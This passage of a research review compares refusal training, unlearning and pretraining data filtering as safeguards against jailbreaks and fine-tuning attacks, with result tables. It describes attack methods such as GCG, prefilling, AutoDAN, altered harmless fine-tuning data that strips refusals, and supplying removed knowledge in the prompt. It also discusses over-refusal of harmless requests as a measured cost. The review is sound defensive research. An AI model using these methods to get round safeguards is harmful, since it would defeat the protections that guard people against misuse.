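| | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| | OLMo-2-1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 73.1 | 16.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 29.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
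| | OLMo-2-1B | 14.2 | 55.8 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 29.2 | 54.5 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

With mathematics as the retained field, DPO beat gradient ascent in only two of the four models. On both one-billion-parameter models, jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time after gradient ascent, compared with 16% and 20% after DPO. One possible reason is that the mathematical training data did little to protect ordinary prose, so gradient ascent damaged the models' ordinary prose as well as their harmful answers. Even with medicine as the retained field, the gap between the two methods for OLMo-2-1B was under two points, on a test of only 100 questions.

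Gradient ascent is the crudest form of unlearning, and the study did not test NPO or RMU. SKU beat DPO in six of the eight rows. Zhang, Yang and colleagues made refusal training look weak partly by choosing a weak version of it, and comparing DPO with plain gradient ascent makes unlearning look weak in much the same way.

The column for field training alone helps explain why gradient ascent did so badly. Training Llama-3.2-3B on harmless medical questions raised jailbreak success from 18.1% to 60.3%, presumably by eroding the refusals the model already had. Gradient ascent lowered this to 25.5%, still above the original model's rate, and the same happened with both medical OLMo models. DPO teaches refusal directly, so it could repair more of the damage, though it too left OLMo-2-1B more vulnerable than the original. SKU may have avoided some of this damage because its medical versions seem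 to have absorbed little of the medical training. They summarised patients' questions about as badly as the original Llama models, and worse than the original OLMo models.

DPO's advantage came with lower scores than gradient ascent on the same summarising test in all four medical models. The researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and chose 0.3 because it preserved enough ability in the kept field. A smaller $\beta$ would probably have suppressed harmful answers further but also reduced that ability more.

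### Forgetting everything outside one field

The study's own method does not need a list of harmful material. The model writes 40,000 random conversations, each with a 64-token user message and a 128-token reply, and training then makes it forget how to write them. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

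where $\mathcal D_r$ holds the medical or mathematical data and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $T$ the length of the text and $u$ the uniform distribution, then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,u\big]-T\log V$$

The KL term measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform and cannot fall below zero. Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, this method therefore has a natural end point, where the model assigns every next token the same probability. Only the second term preserves the model's ability to write, and only about the kept field.

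Jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against these models, in both fields and on both test sets. To see why, the researchers projected the models' last-layer activations onto a two-dimensional map. After gradient ascent, plain harmful questions fell in a region that the model had forgotten, but a jailbreak prompt moved them towards ordinary requests, and some got past the unlearning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had found the same kind of shift in a model without either safeguard and used it to explain why SFT fails. The shift appears to weaken unlearning too, at least when the forget set contains only plain harmful questions. If a model has forgotten everything except medicine, a disguised request still falls in the forgotten region.

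The effect of shortening the invented user messages supports this explanation. When the researchers cut them from 64 tokens to 16, jailbreak success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from at most 0.3% to between 33% and 40%, though plain harmful questions still succeeded no more than 2% of the time. Shortening the replies made almost no difference, so the protection seems to come from covering a wide range of inputs.

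In exchange, the model loses nearly all its other abilities. The medical version of OLMo-2-7B fell from 71.3% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and from 44.2% to 23.1% on MMLU, slightly below guessing. It kept some skills close to medicine, including school biology and giving advice on sleep. The protection presumably doesn't extend to harmful medical questions either, since they resemble the material that training preserves. Light fine-tuning on 400 harmless examples also undid much of the protection, raising attack success to about 40%.

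Users of such a model see a fixed refusal instead of gibberish when its next-token predictions are close enough to uniform. The check amounts to measuring the average entropy of those predictions as the model writes. The threshold is 5 nats, about the uncertainty of a choice among 150 equally likely tokens. The gradient-ascent and Eraser models had the same check. The DPO model did not need one, but it also was not trained for the same task. *Exclusive Unlearning* acknowledges that its own method works under a stricter constraint, and a fairer comparison would be with a model trained to refuse every request outside medicine.

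### Jailbreak prompts in the refusal training

More data of the same kind may not prepare a model for disguised requests. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained refusal and unlearning versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B from a pool of data that included jailbreak prompts. The pool combined 10,000 examples from each of two safety datasets with 10,000 ordinary conversations. Their own method, RepBend, pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original values and pulls the model's responses to harmful requests towards a single refusal-like direction.

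The table's first two columns of figures are attack success rates in per cent. The mixed set contains plain and jailbroken requests. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests from XSTest and from a second set, which is worded like jailbreaks. R2D2 is a public model that other researchers trained.

| Model | Training | Plain requests | Mixed set | XSTest answered | Jailbreak-like harmless requests answered |
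|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None added | 50.9 | 53.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| | SFT | 4.7 | 15.5 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
| | DPO | 25.6 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 99.6 |
| | NPO | 0.1 | 2.8 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| | RMU | 3.8 | 7.5 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| | Circuit breaking | 16.3 | 16.3 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| | RepBend | 1.6 | 9.0 | 84.9 | 93.6 |
| | R2D2 | 5.6 | 44.5 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 22.2 | 15.5 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
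| | SFT | 1.6 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| | DPO | 3.1 | 0.7 | 63.1 | 28.4 |
| | NPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 43.2 |
| | RMU | 9.4 | 11.8 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| | Circuit breaking | 3.8 | 7.9 | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| | RepBend | 0.3 | 7.3 | 84.1 | 89.2 |

On Llama-3, DPO and NPO gave almost equal protection, but both made the model refuse most harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. On Mistral, more than a third of the mixed requests still succeeded after the same DPO recipe, while NPO stopped nearly all of them. DPO used only paired answers from one of the safety datasets, while NPO also had a retain set, which may be why DPO made Llama-3 refuse so often.

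SFT improved the most compared with the earlier study. Trained on thousands of examples, including jailbreaks, it did better than RMU on Llama-3 and at least as well as circuit breaking on Mistral. But the mixed set resembles the training data, and Yousefpour and colleagues report no results for SFT or DPO against GCG or prefilling. Those two attacks had exposed SFT's main weakness, so we can't tell from these results whether more data fixes it.

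R2D2 is the clearest case of refusal trained against a strong attack. Its developers fine-tuned it on a pool of harmful prompts that an automated search kept updating. GCG succeeded against it 8.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for NPO, 11.6% for RMU and 25.0% for circuit breaking on Mistral. But prefilling succeeded 47.1% of the time against R2D2 and less than 9% of the time against each of the other three. Persuasive rewriting also succeeded more often against R2D2 than against any of them. Zou and colleagues also found that R2D2's resistance to GCG carried over poorly to other attacks. This fits the original argument for unlearning, that a defence aimed at requests has to keep up with new ways of disguising them. The comparison is loose, however, because R2D2 and the other models were trained on different data.

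NPO's good results have not been easy to reproduce either. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried NPO as a baseline because it had done so well for Yousefpour and colleagues. The version tested, which had no retain set, still did not work well after much tuning, and the paper left it out of its results. If other groups have dropped NPO after similar trouble without saying so, published tables make it look more dependable than it is.

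### Refusing the attacks that already worked

Another way to strengthen refusal is to attack the model and then train it to refuse. Two papers use a baseline of this kind, called RSFT, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared RSFT with Eraser, Safe Unlearning, circuit breaking and their own method, constrained knowledge unlearning (CKU). CKU estimates which neurons matter most for ordinary instructions, freezes the top 80% in the layers it edits, and runs gradient ascent on the rest.

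In January 2026, *JPU* added jailbreak path unlearning and a new test of about 70,000 prompts, which six attack methods produced from the same 50 harmful requests. Its GCG figures for the older defences match those of Li, Shi and colleagues to the second decimal place, so the two sets count as one experiment. The table gives attack success in per cent. AdvExtent contains new wordings of the topics in AdvBench.

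| Defence | Llama-2: GCG, AdvBench | Llama-2: GCG, AdvExtent | Llama-2: mixed jailbreaks | Llama-3: GCG, AdvBench | Llama-3: GCG, AdvExtent | Llama-3: mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5 | 4.1 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Refusal (RSFT) | 2.3 | 1.0 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 15.1 |
| Eraser | 4.6 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 1.9 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 15.7 |
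| Circuit breaking | 4.8 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| CKU | 4.2 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| JPU | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.2 |

Refusal training beat all four older defences in every GCG column. The margins are small in absolute terms. On AdvBench with Llama-2, 2.3% and 4.2% are 12 and 22 of the 520 requests. The GCG tests also used three fixed strings from earlier work rather than a new search against each model. Li, Shi and colleagues took their settings for RSFT from Eraser's paper, where the refusal baseline was trained on successful GCG attacks. If they also used its training attacks, their RSFT model had already been trained on GCG attacks.

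The scoring may also favour refusal training. Li, Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list, and *JPU* followed their procedure. Refusal training teaches models to use exactly these phrases. Gibberish or a harmless wrong answer from an unlearned model, however, counts as a jailbreak.

Refusal training lost its lead when the attacks changed. AutoDAN succeeded on 16.1% of AdvExtent requests against the refusal-trained Llama-2, compared with 12.7% to 13.7% for CKU, circuit breaking and Safe Unlearning. Only Eraser did worse. On the mixed jailbreaks, refusal training came last on Llama-2. On Llama-3 it ranked in the middle, but the older defences were so close to each other and to the undefended model that none of them seems to have helped much. RSFT also reduced usefulness more. It made Llama-2 refuse 36.4% of the harmless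 XSTest questions, up from 28.8%, while CKU lowered the rate to 25.6%.

Both starting models in this table already had extensive safety training, so every version labeled "unlearned" combines refusal training with unlearning. Safe Unlearning and Eraser, the method of Lu and colleagues, also train the model on refusals.

### Routes around the erased parameters

*JPU* offers an explanation for why the older unlearning defences fail. The researchers took a model treated with Eraser and estimated which parameters mattered most when it processed plain harmful requests and which mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded. The two groups overlapped very little in the middle layers. Eraser had changed the parameters that plain requests use but left alone others that the jailbreaks used. Towards the final layers, the two groups converged, and the jailbreaks produced the same kind of answer as plain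 harmful requests.

This matches the account in *Exclusive Unlearning*, in which disguised requests fall outside the region that unlearning covered. It is less clear whether this distinguishes unlearning from refusal training, because the researchers did not trace the routes in the refusal-trained model, where jailbreaks may avoid the trained parameters in the same way. Importance scores also only estimate what a parameter does.

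Their remedy repeatedly attacks the current model, keeps the prompts that it fails to refuse, and traces which connections carry those prompts towards the word "Sure" at the start of a reply. It then updates about 5% of the connections to lower

$$\mathcal L_{\text{JPU}}=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal B_t}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}(x)+4\,\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}(x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{useful}}$$

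where $\mathcal B_t$ is the current batch of successful jailbreaks. The first term rewards a standard refusal, the second pulls the activations towards those of safe behaviour, and the third preserves general ability. No term lowers the probability of a harmful answer directly. Despite its name, the strongest defence in the table is closer to refusal training on fresh jailbreaks, applied to carefully chosen connections, than to gradient ascent or NPO.

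The newer defence's lead on the mixed jailbreaks comes partly from having trained on similar attacks. Five of the six attack methods in that test also supplied training prompts, and the harmful requests used in training came from the same set of 50 as those in the test. The test templates were held out of training, but the older defences had no comparable preparation. Ablations give better evidence that the design matters. A version that trained on a fixed pool of attacks did worse than one that kept finding new ones, and a version that updated randomly chosen connections did little better than the undefended model.

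### Tests with other rivals and other facts

Some recent work leaves refusal training out altogether. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, compared only unlearning methods, though they scored them by how often the model's replies contained refusal words. Their method is a response to the finding that fine-tuning brings unlearned material back. They argue that training takes a shortcut, turning previously idle weights into suppressors and leaving the harmful ones intact. For each weight $\theta_i$ they compute

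$$a_i=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

which is positive if the weight currently helps to produce the harmful answer. A mask then largely blocks changes to weights where $a_i$ is zero or negative, and a second mask protects weights that matter for general ability.

On Llama-3-8B, the original model refused 79.6% of jailbroken requests. The proposed method raised this to 93.9%, CKU to 93.5% and ELM to 92.7%. After retraining on part of the forget set, the proposed method's refusal rate was still 91.7%, while CKU's fell to 80.3% and ELM's to 81.3%. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-3B, removing the mask against suppressors barely changed the refusal rate before retraining (90.5%, compared with 91.0% for the full method) but lowered it after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%. If the mask does produce deeper erasure, this made the model more resistant to retraining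 but barely more resistant to jailbreaks.

*RWKU* (2024) tests methods for making models forget facts about 200 famous people. One method, rejection tuning, trains a model to decline questions about them. The benchmark has 6,984 attack probes of nine kinds, which according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) include role play, background hints and questions in other languages. Unlearned models leaked more under these attacks than under direct questions. The benchmark scores a reply by how closely its words match the correct answer, so a refusal and a wrong answer both count as forgetting. This puts unlearning and refusal training on the same scale, which keyword counts and letter accuracy do not. Word overlap is still a crude measure of leaked facts. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses it as a low-compute guide for tuning and for comparison with older work, but relies mainly on a model judge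 for evaluation.

*Decouple to Forget* (October 2026) ran the AIM jailbreak on models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional biographies. The models trained with gradient ascent and NPO still did not give the target answers, but their fluency collapsed. The DPO model stayed more fluent, but it forgot only moderately and lost some knowledge of the biographies it should have kept. Judged by attack success rate alone, the gradient ascent and NPO models would have looked safer than the DPO model.

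### Why the studies disagree

More data and jailbreak prompts improve refusal training, but neither predicts whether it beats unlearning. *Exclusive Unlearning* trained DPO on 40,000 pairs without jailbreaks, and DPO beat gradient ascent on some models but did much worse on others. Yousefpour and colleagues included jailbreaks, and DPO matched NPO only on Llama-3, which already had much stronger refusals than Mistral. A model's existing safety training may matter more than either factor, since refusal training can build on the refusals the model already has.

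Researchers also have a stake in these results, because nearly every comparison appears in a paper that proposes a new defence. The new defence nearly always performs best. Yousefpour and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and loss weights for their own defence, RepBend, but report only one setting each for SFT and DPO. Łucki and colleagues, who were not proposing a defence, found that no method was consistently best.

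Some refusal training methods are stronger than the baselines used in these papers. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several, including DeRTa and training models to correct themselves before they produce harmful text. But DeRTa did much worse than circuit breaking in tests by Li, Han and colleagues, so a more elaborate method won't necessarily match it. None of the studies in the table below includes a model trained to reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse.

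| Study | Harmful training data | Jailbreaks in refusal training | Earlier safety training | How it scores replies | Own defence | Result under prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | 100 questions | No | Weak after harmless fine-tuning | Classifier | Safe Unlearning | Unlearning far ahead of SFT, but not of small-β DPO |
| Łucki and colleagues | Thousands of questions | No | Little | Answer letters | None | Order changes with subject and format |
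| Yousefpour and colleagues | Shared pool; DPO used part of it | Yes | Little in Mistral, strong in Llama-3 | Classifier | RepBend | NPO ahead of DPO on Mistral, level on Llama-3 |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | 520 requests for CKU | Yes | Strong | Refusal phrases | CKU | Refusal ahead under GCG, mostly behind under AutoDAN |
| *JPU* | Up to 50 requests for JPU | Yes | Strong | Refusal phrases | JPU | Refusal last on Llama-2 and mid-table on Llama-3 under mixed jailbreaks |
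| *Exclusive Unlearning* | 40,000 examples per method | No | Present, then eroded by field training | Classifier | Exclusive Unlearning | DPO ahead of gradient ascent in six of eight tests, behind SKU in most |

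## Choosing between removal and refusal

Because the test results are so divided, a developer also has to consider what an attacker can access. Someone using a chat window can only write prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also train a hosted copy of the model on their own examples, though the developer still holds the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can prompt it, fine-tune it and edit its weights directly, so a safeguard that works well in a chat window may offer almost no protection once the weights are public.

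### When users can only write prompts

For a hosted chat model, the main concern is that attackers can use prompts to get usable answers. Neither refusal training nor unlearning is consistently better at preventing this, so the choice between them depends more on differences that robustness scores don't measure.

A refusal can depend on who is asking. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A model that has lost the relevant virology can't help them any more than it can help an attacker. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, sorts 542 expert-written prompts by who should get an answer. For general users, models should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts. They should answer another 149 only for verified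 researchers, and the remaining 144 for everyone.

Marshall and colleagues gave the prompts to 52 models as plain questions, without jailbreaks. Refusal rates on the two restricted groups ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also declined nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly ones close to the boundary. Refusal rates on the restricted groups alone would not show this, which is why *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that tests of a safeguard should also measure the legitimate access it restricts.

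Developers can also adjust refusals after release. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. Filters in the service around the model produced none of the refusals in the first test but almost all of them in the second. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so protection that is easy to change can also weaken.

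A user who gets a refusal knows the system has declined, and can rephrase the question or apply for access. The service can also record the attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends logging the prompts, tool calls and outputs of biology agents, so that developers can report incidents and withdraw a dangerous model quickly. If an unlearned model replies with a false fact instead, nothing in the exchange marks it as unusual. However, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) note in *UnUnlearning* that a model's refusal to give a particular chemical recipe can help a malicious user work out which recipes are worth pursuing.

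False answers are a problem with unlearning. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. When asked about it, an RMU model invented a description, and an NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. Invented details may mislead an attacker, but they could also mislead a doctor. On open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions, the RMU model declined to answer or said it didn't know only 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the original model.

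Adding refusal training after RMU raised the refusal rate to 63.4%, but it fell to 26.2% after a single follow-up question. Gu and colleagues got more stable refusals by steering the activations on hazardous text towards a direction associated with declining, instead of RMU's random one. The inventors of circuit breaking had suggested a similar change as future work. The resulting model declined 60.9% of the questions at first and 45.4% after the follow-up. With a different unlearning method as the starting point, the figures were 64.3% and 63.0%. The follow-ups were mild questions that an ordinary user might ask, so the results show how consistently the models admit ignorance, not how well they resist jailbreaks.

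A developer can remove a capability for some users and keep it for others by planning for this during pretraining, the main training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Text from each field always updated its own module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. Switching off the virology module removed most of the model's virology capability, about as well as training a separate model without virology text. One training run replaced five, and the developer could switch the module back on for a trusted laboratory. The largest models had five billion weights, so it is unclear how well this would work in frontier models.

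### What developers say they use

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had judged Claude Fable 5 able to give a malicious actor significant help towards a biological weapon, and had launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Separate classifiers detect restricted requests and harmful outputs. When one flags something, the service passes the request to Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer, but from a model that is less capable in biology and would be less help to an attacker.

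Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. If the company had removed the knowledge from Fable 5 itself, it could not have corrected an overly broad safeguard by retraining a classifier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer and is for vetted users. The company also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Its account of these safeguards does not mention unlearning, perhaps because deleting the knowledge from the weights would also take it away from vetted users and life scientists.

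It is harder to tell how much developers rely on data filtering, which means removing hazardous text before pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories use a basic form of it for safety. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that none of the developers who had mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Anthropic's summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise mentions data cleaning and filtering only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its developer's safety work as data filtering followed by safety training, but the filters it names target explicit content and personal data, not biology.

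Other companies' statements are less specific about methods. In *OpenAI*, written for Bloomberg, Coulton (2025) reported the company's "layered safety stack" strategy for cybersecurity. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and that Google applied precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro after the model reached an early-warning threshold for weapons risks.

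### When users can fine-tune a hosted model

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. The developer's main worry here is that a customer's training will remove the safeguard, perhaps by accident. Neither refusal training nor unlearning withstands this well.

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) showed how little data it takes to remove refusals. The attack relies on refusals nearly always beginning in one of a few fixed ways. The researchers altered 1,000 harmless examples from a public dataset so that training on them would weaken the model's habit of completing a refusal. A provider that screens uploads only for harmful content could easily miss these examples because they contain none.

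The table gives safety scores in per cent on three sets of harmful requests, where higher is safer.

| Model | Fine-tuning | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 94.4 | 78.9 | 92.1 |
| | Ordinary harmless data | 88.5 | 34.8 | 79.4 |
| | Altered harmless data | 33.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 100.0 | 81.4 | 99.4 |
| | Ordinary harmless data | 96.5 | 66.8 | 92.7 |
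| | Altered harmless data | 33.9 | 21.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 99.2 | 53.6 | 90.3 |
| | Ordinary harmless data | 74.8 | 35.7 | 67.6 |
| | Altered harmless data | 36.2 | 47.7 | 39.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened every model, in one case by 44 points, so a well-meaning customer can lose much of the protection. The altered data did far more damage in eight of the nine comparisons. The attack also worked on closed models, lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's AdvBench score from 99.6% to 54.0%, although Guo and colleagues used the full dataset for these models instead of 1,000 examples. They measured only whether the models complied and did not try to preserve general ability, so it is unclear how useful the harmful answers were.

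Screening the training data helps only partly. *DataShield* (2026) removed the 20% of ordinary training examples that seemed most likely to weaken safety. Attacks then succeeded less often, but some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

Unlearning does not protect a model that customers can fine-tune, since Hu and colleagues, among others, undid it by training on small amounts of harmless data. The developer can still run classifiers on all of the tuned model's inputs and outputs, because the customer's training does not change the classifiers. Among safeguards inside the model, the evidence favours filtering the pretraining data.

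### When anyone can download the weights

Once the weights are public, users can run the model without the developer's classifiers, logs or identity checks. Attackers can also fine-tune it for as long as they can afford, so a safeguard's value depends on how much work it adds to restoring the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training and unlearning both add very little. Filtering the training data adds much more, because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned.

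*Deep Ignorance* is the fullest test of this approach on language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To find hazardous documents, they had another language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 8% of pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. The stronger filter removed all these documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of training but, in the last 50 billion tokens, used a small classifier to keep the ones that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and scores on unrelated general tests did not noticeably fall.

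The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. A model can therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any hazardous biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together.

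For the main fine-tuning attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the WMDP biology forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. They put the improvement over existing safeguards at more than tenfold, since fine-tuning had usually undone those within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

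O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is modest in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. They argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the biology forget set consists largely of published papers, so an attacker might be able to assemble something similar for much less.

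Filtering and circuit breaking performed more similarly against prompt attacks. Without an attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden, bringing scores down to chance. Filtering also did better on average against a universal GCG string. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt began with 16 worked examples, and combining the two made the models robust to that attack as well. For a model that users can reach only through prompts, even this strong form of removal had no overall advantage over a method that uses far fewer resources and is applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models chat or refusal training, so the experiment does not compare filtering with refusals.

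Other studies also support filtering, but their estimates of its advantage differ. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much fine-tuning a protected model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Removing whole documents raised this to only 1.5 times the amount needed to undo RMU, while removing individual medical words and phrases raised it to 13 times. The smaller figure is far below the tenfold gain in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the studies used different filters, baselines and measures of recovery. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) added gradient ascent on the unwanted text to pretraining on filtered data. A model with one billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.

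Filtering has drawbacks that these tests only partly measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering is expensive, misclassifies some data and can lower the quality of the dataset. A developer also has to decide what to remove before training, and can correct a mistake only with further training. Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. They suspect that filtering can stop a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as writing abuse. Developers still need refusals for harms of that second kind.

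### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from a model does not stop users from putting it back in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If $M$ is the original model and $\hat M$ is the model after removal, an attacker looks for a context $c$ such that

$$\hat M(c,x)\approx M(x)$$

for a forbidden request $x$. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has forgotten what a tiger is. It still knows about cats, large animals and stripes, so a user can describe a tiger in those terms and the model can reason about it. The developer could delete stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. The same holds for a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, so even perfect unlearning does not prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still need to filter what goes into and comes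 out of the model.

This risk depends on how much the attacker has to supply. Someone who can paste in complete instructions hardly needs the model. The risk is greater if the model can work out the rest from a short description using ordinary chemistry or biology, or if it can search the web for what it lacks. *UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often such attacks would work.

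In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested the easiest case, where a model only has to find a fact in a passage. This is far easier than working out a missing step. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked models these questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, filtered models did well, much like unfiltered ones. Models with circuit breaking, whether filtered or not, generally failed to use the abstract even though it contained the answer.

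Protein design presents a harder case. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, red-teamers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial sequences and structures in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed such sequences from the training data. The model's general knowledge of proteins was enough to fill in the missing parts.

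For other purposes, it helps if a model can still use removed knowledge when a user supplies it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues point out in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that users may still want a model to work with private or copyrighted text they provide, even after the developer has removed it from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing biology, another way to make removal depend on who the user is.

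The circuit-breaking result also gives some reason to doubt that removal is always better than suppression. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish unlearning that aims to delete knowledge from unlearning that only keeps it out of a model's replies, and suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful content. On a hosted model, suppression can also block knowledge supplied in the prompt, which deletion cannot do. But the same block would presumably stop the model from summarising a paper that a virologist pastes in.

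### Whether the layers fail together

Since each safeguard has a different weakness, developers have good reason to combine them. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same requests. If two layers fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, 1% of dangerous requests get past both layers. With a correlation of 0.5 between the failures, that share rises to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing.

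Some evidence suggests that refusal and unlearning fail separately. In one unlearned model, deleting the direction behind its refusals left its hazardous-biology score unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* similarly found that filtering and circuit breaking each held up against attacks that defeated the other. But attacks are as easy to combine as defences. When O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. The formula describes an average over requests, but an attacker looks for the request and the method that get through every layer at once.

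Layers can also share blind spots. Marshall and colleagues found one theme, which they do not name for safety reasons, on which most of the 52 models answered every question. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models let through. Models from competing companies shared this weakness, perhaps because their developers had similar ideas of what counts as dangerous. If a company uses one list of hazardous topics to write its classifier's rules, train its refusals and filter its data, anything missing from the list could get past all three.

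Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which could mislead both a classifier and a model trained to refuse. Filtering should be less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on recognising the user's intentions. Fine-tuning can undo both refusal training and unlearning, so combining them adds little protection once an attacker can change the weights.

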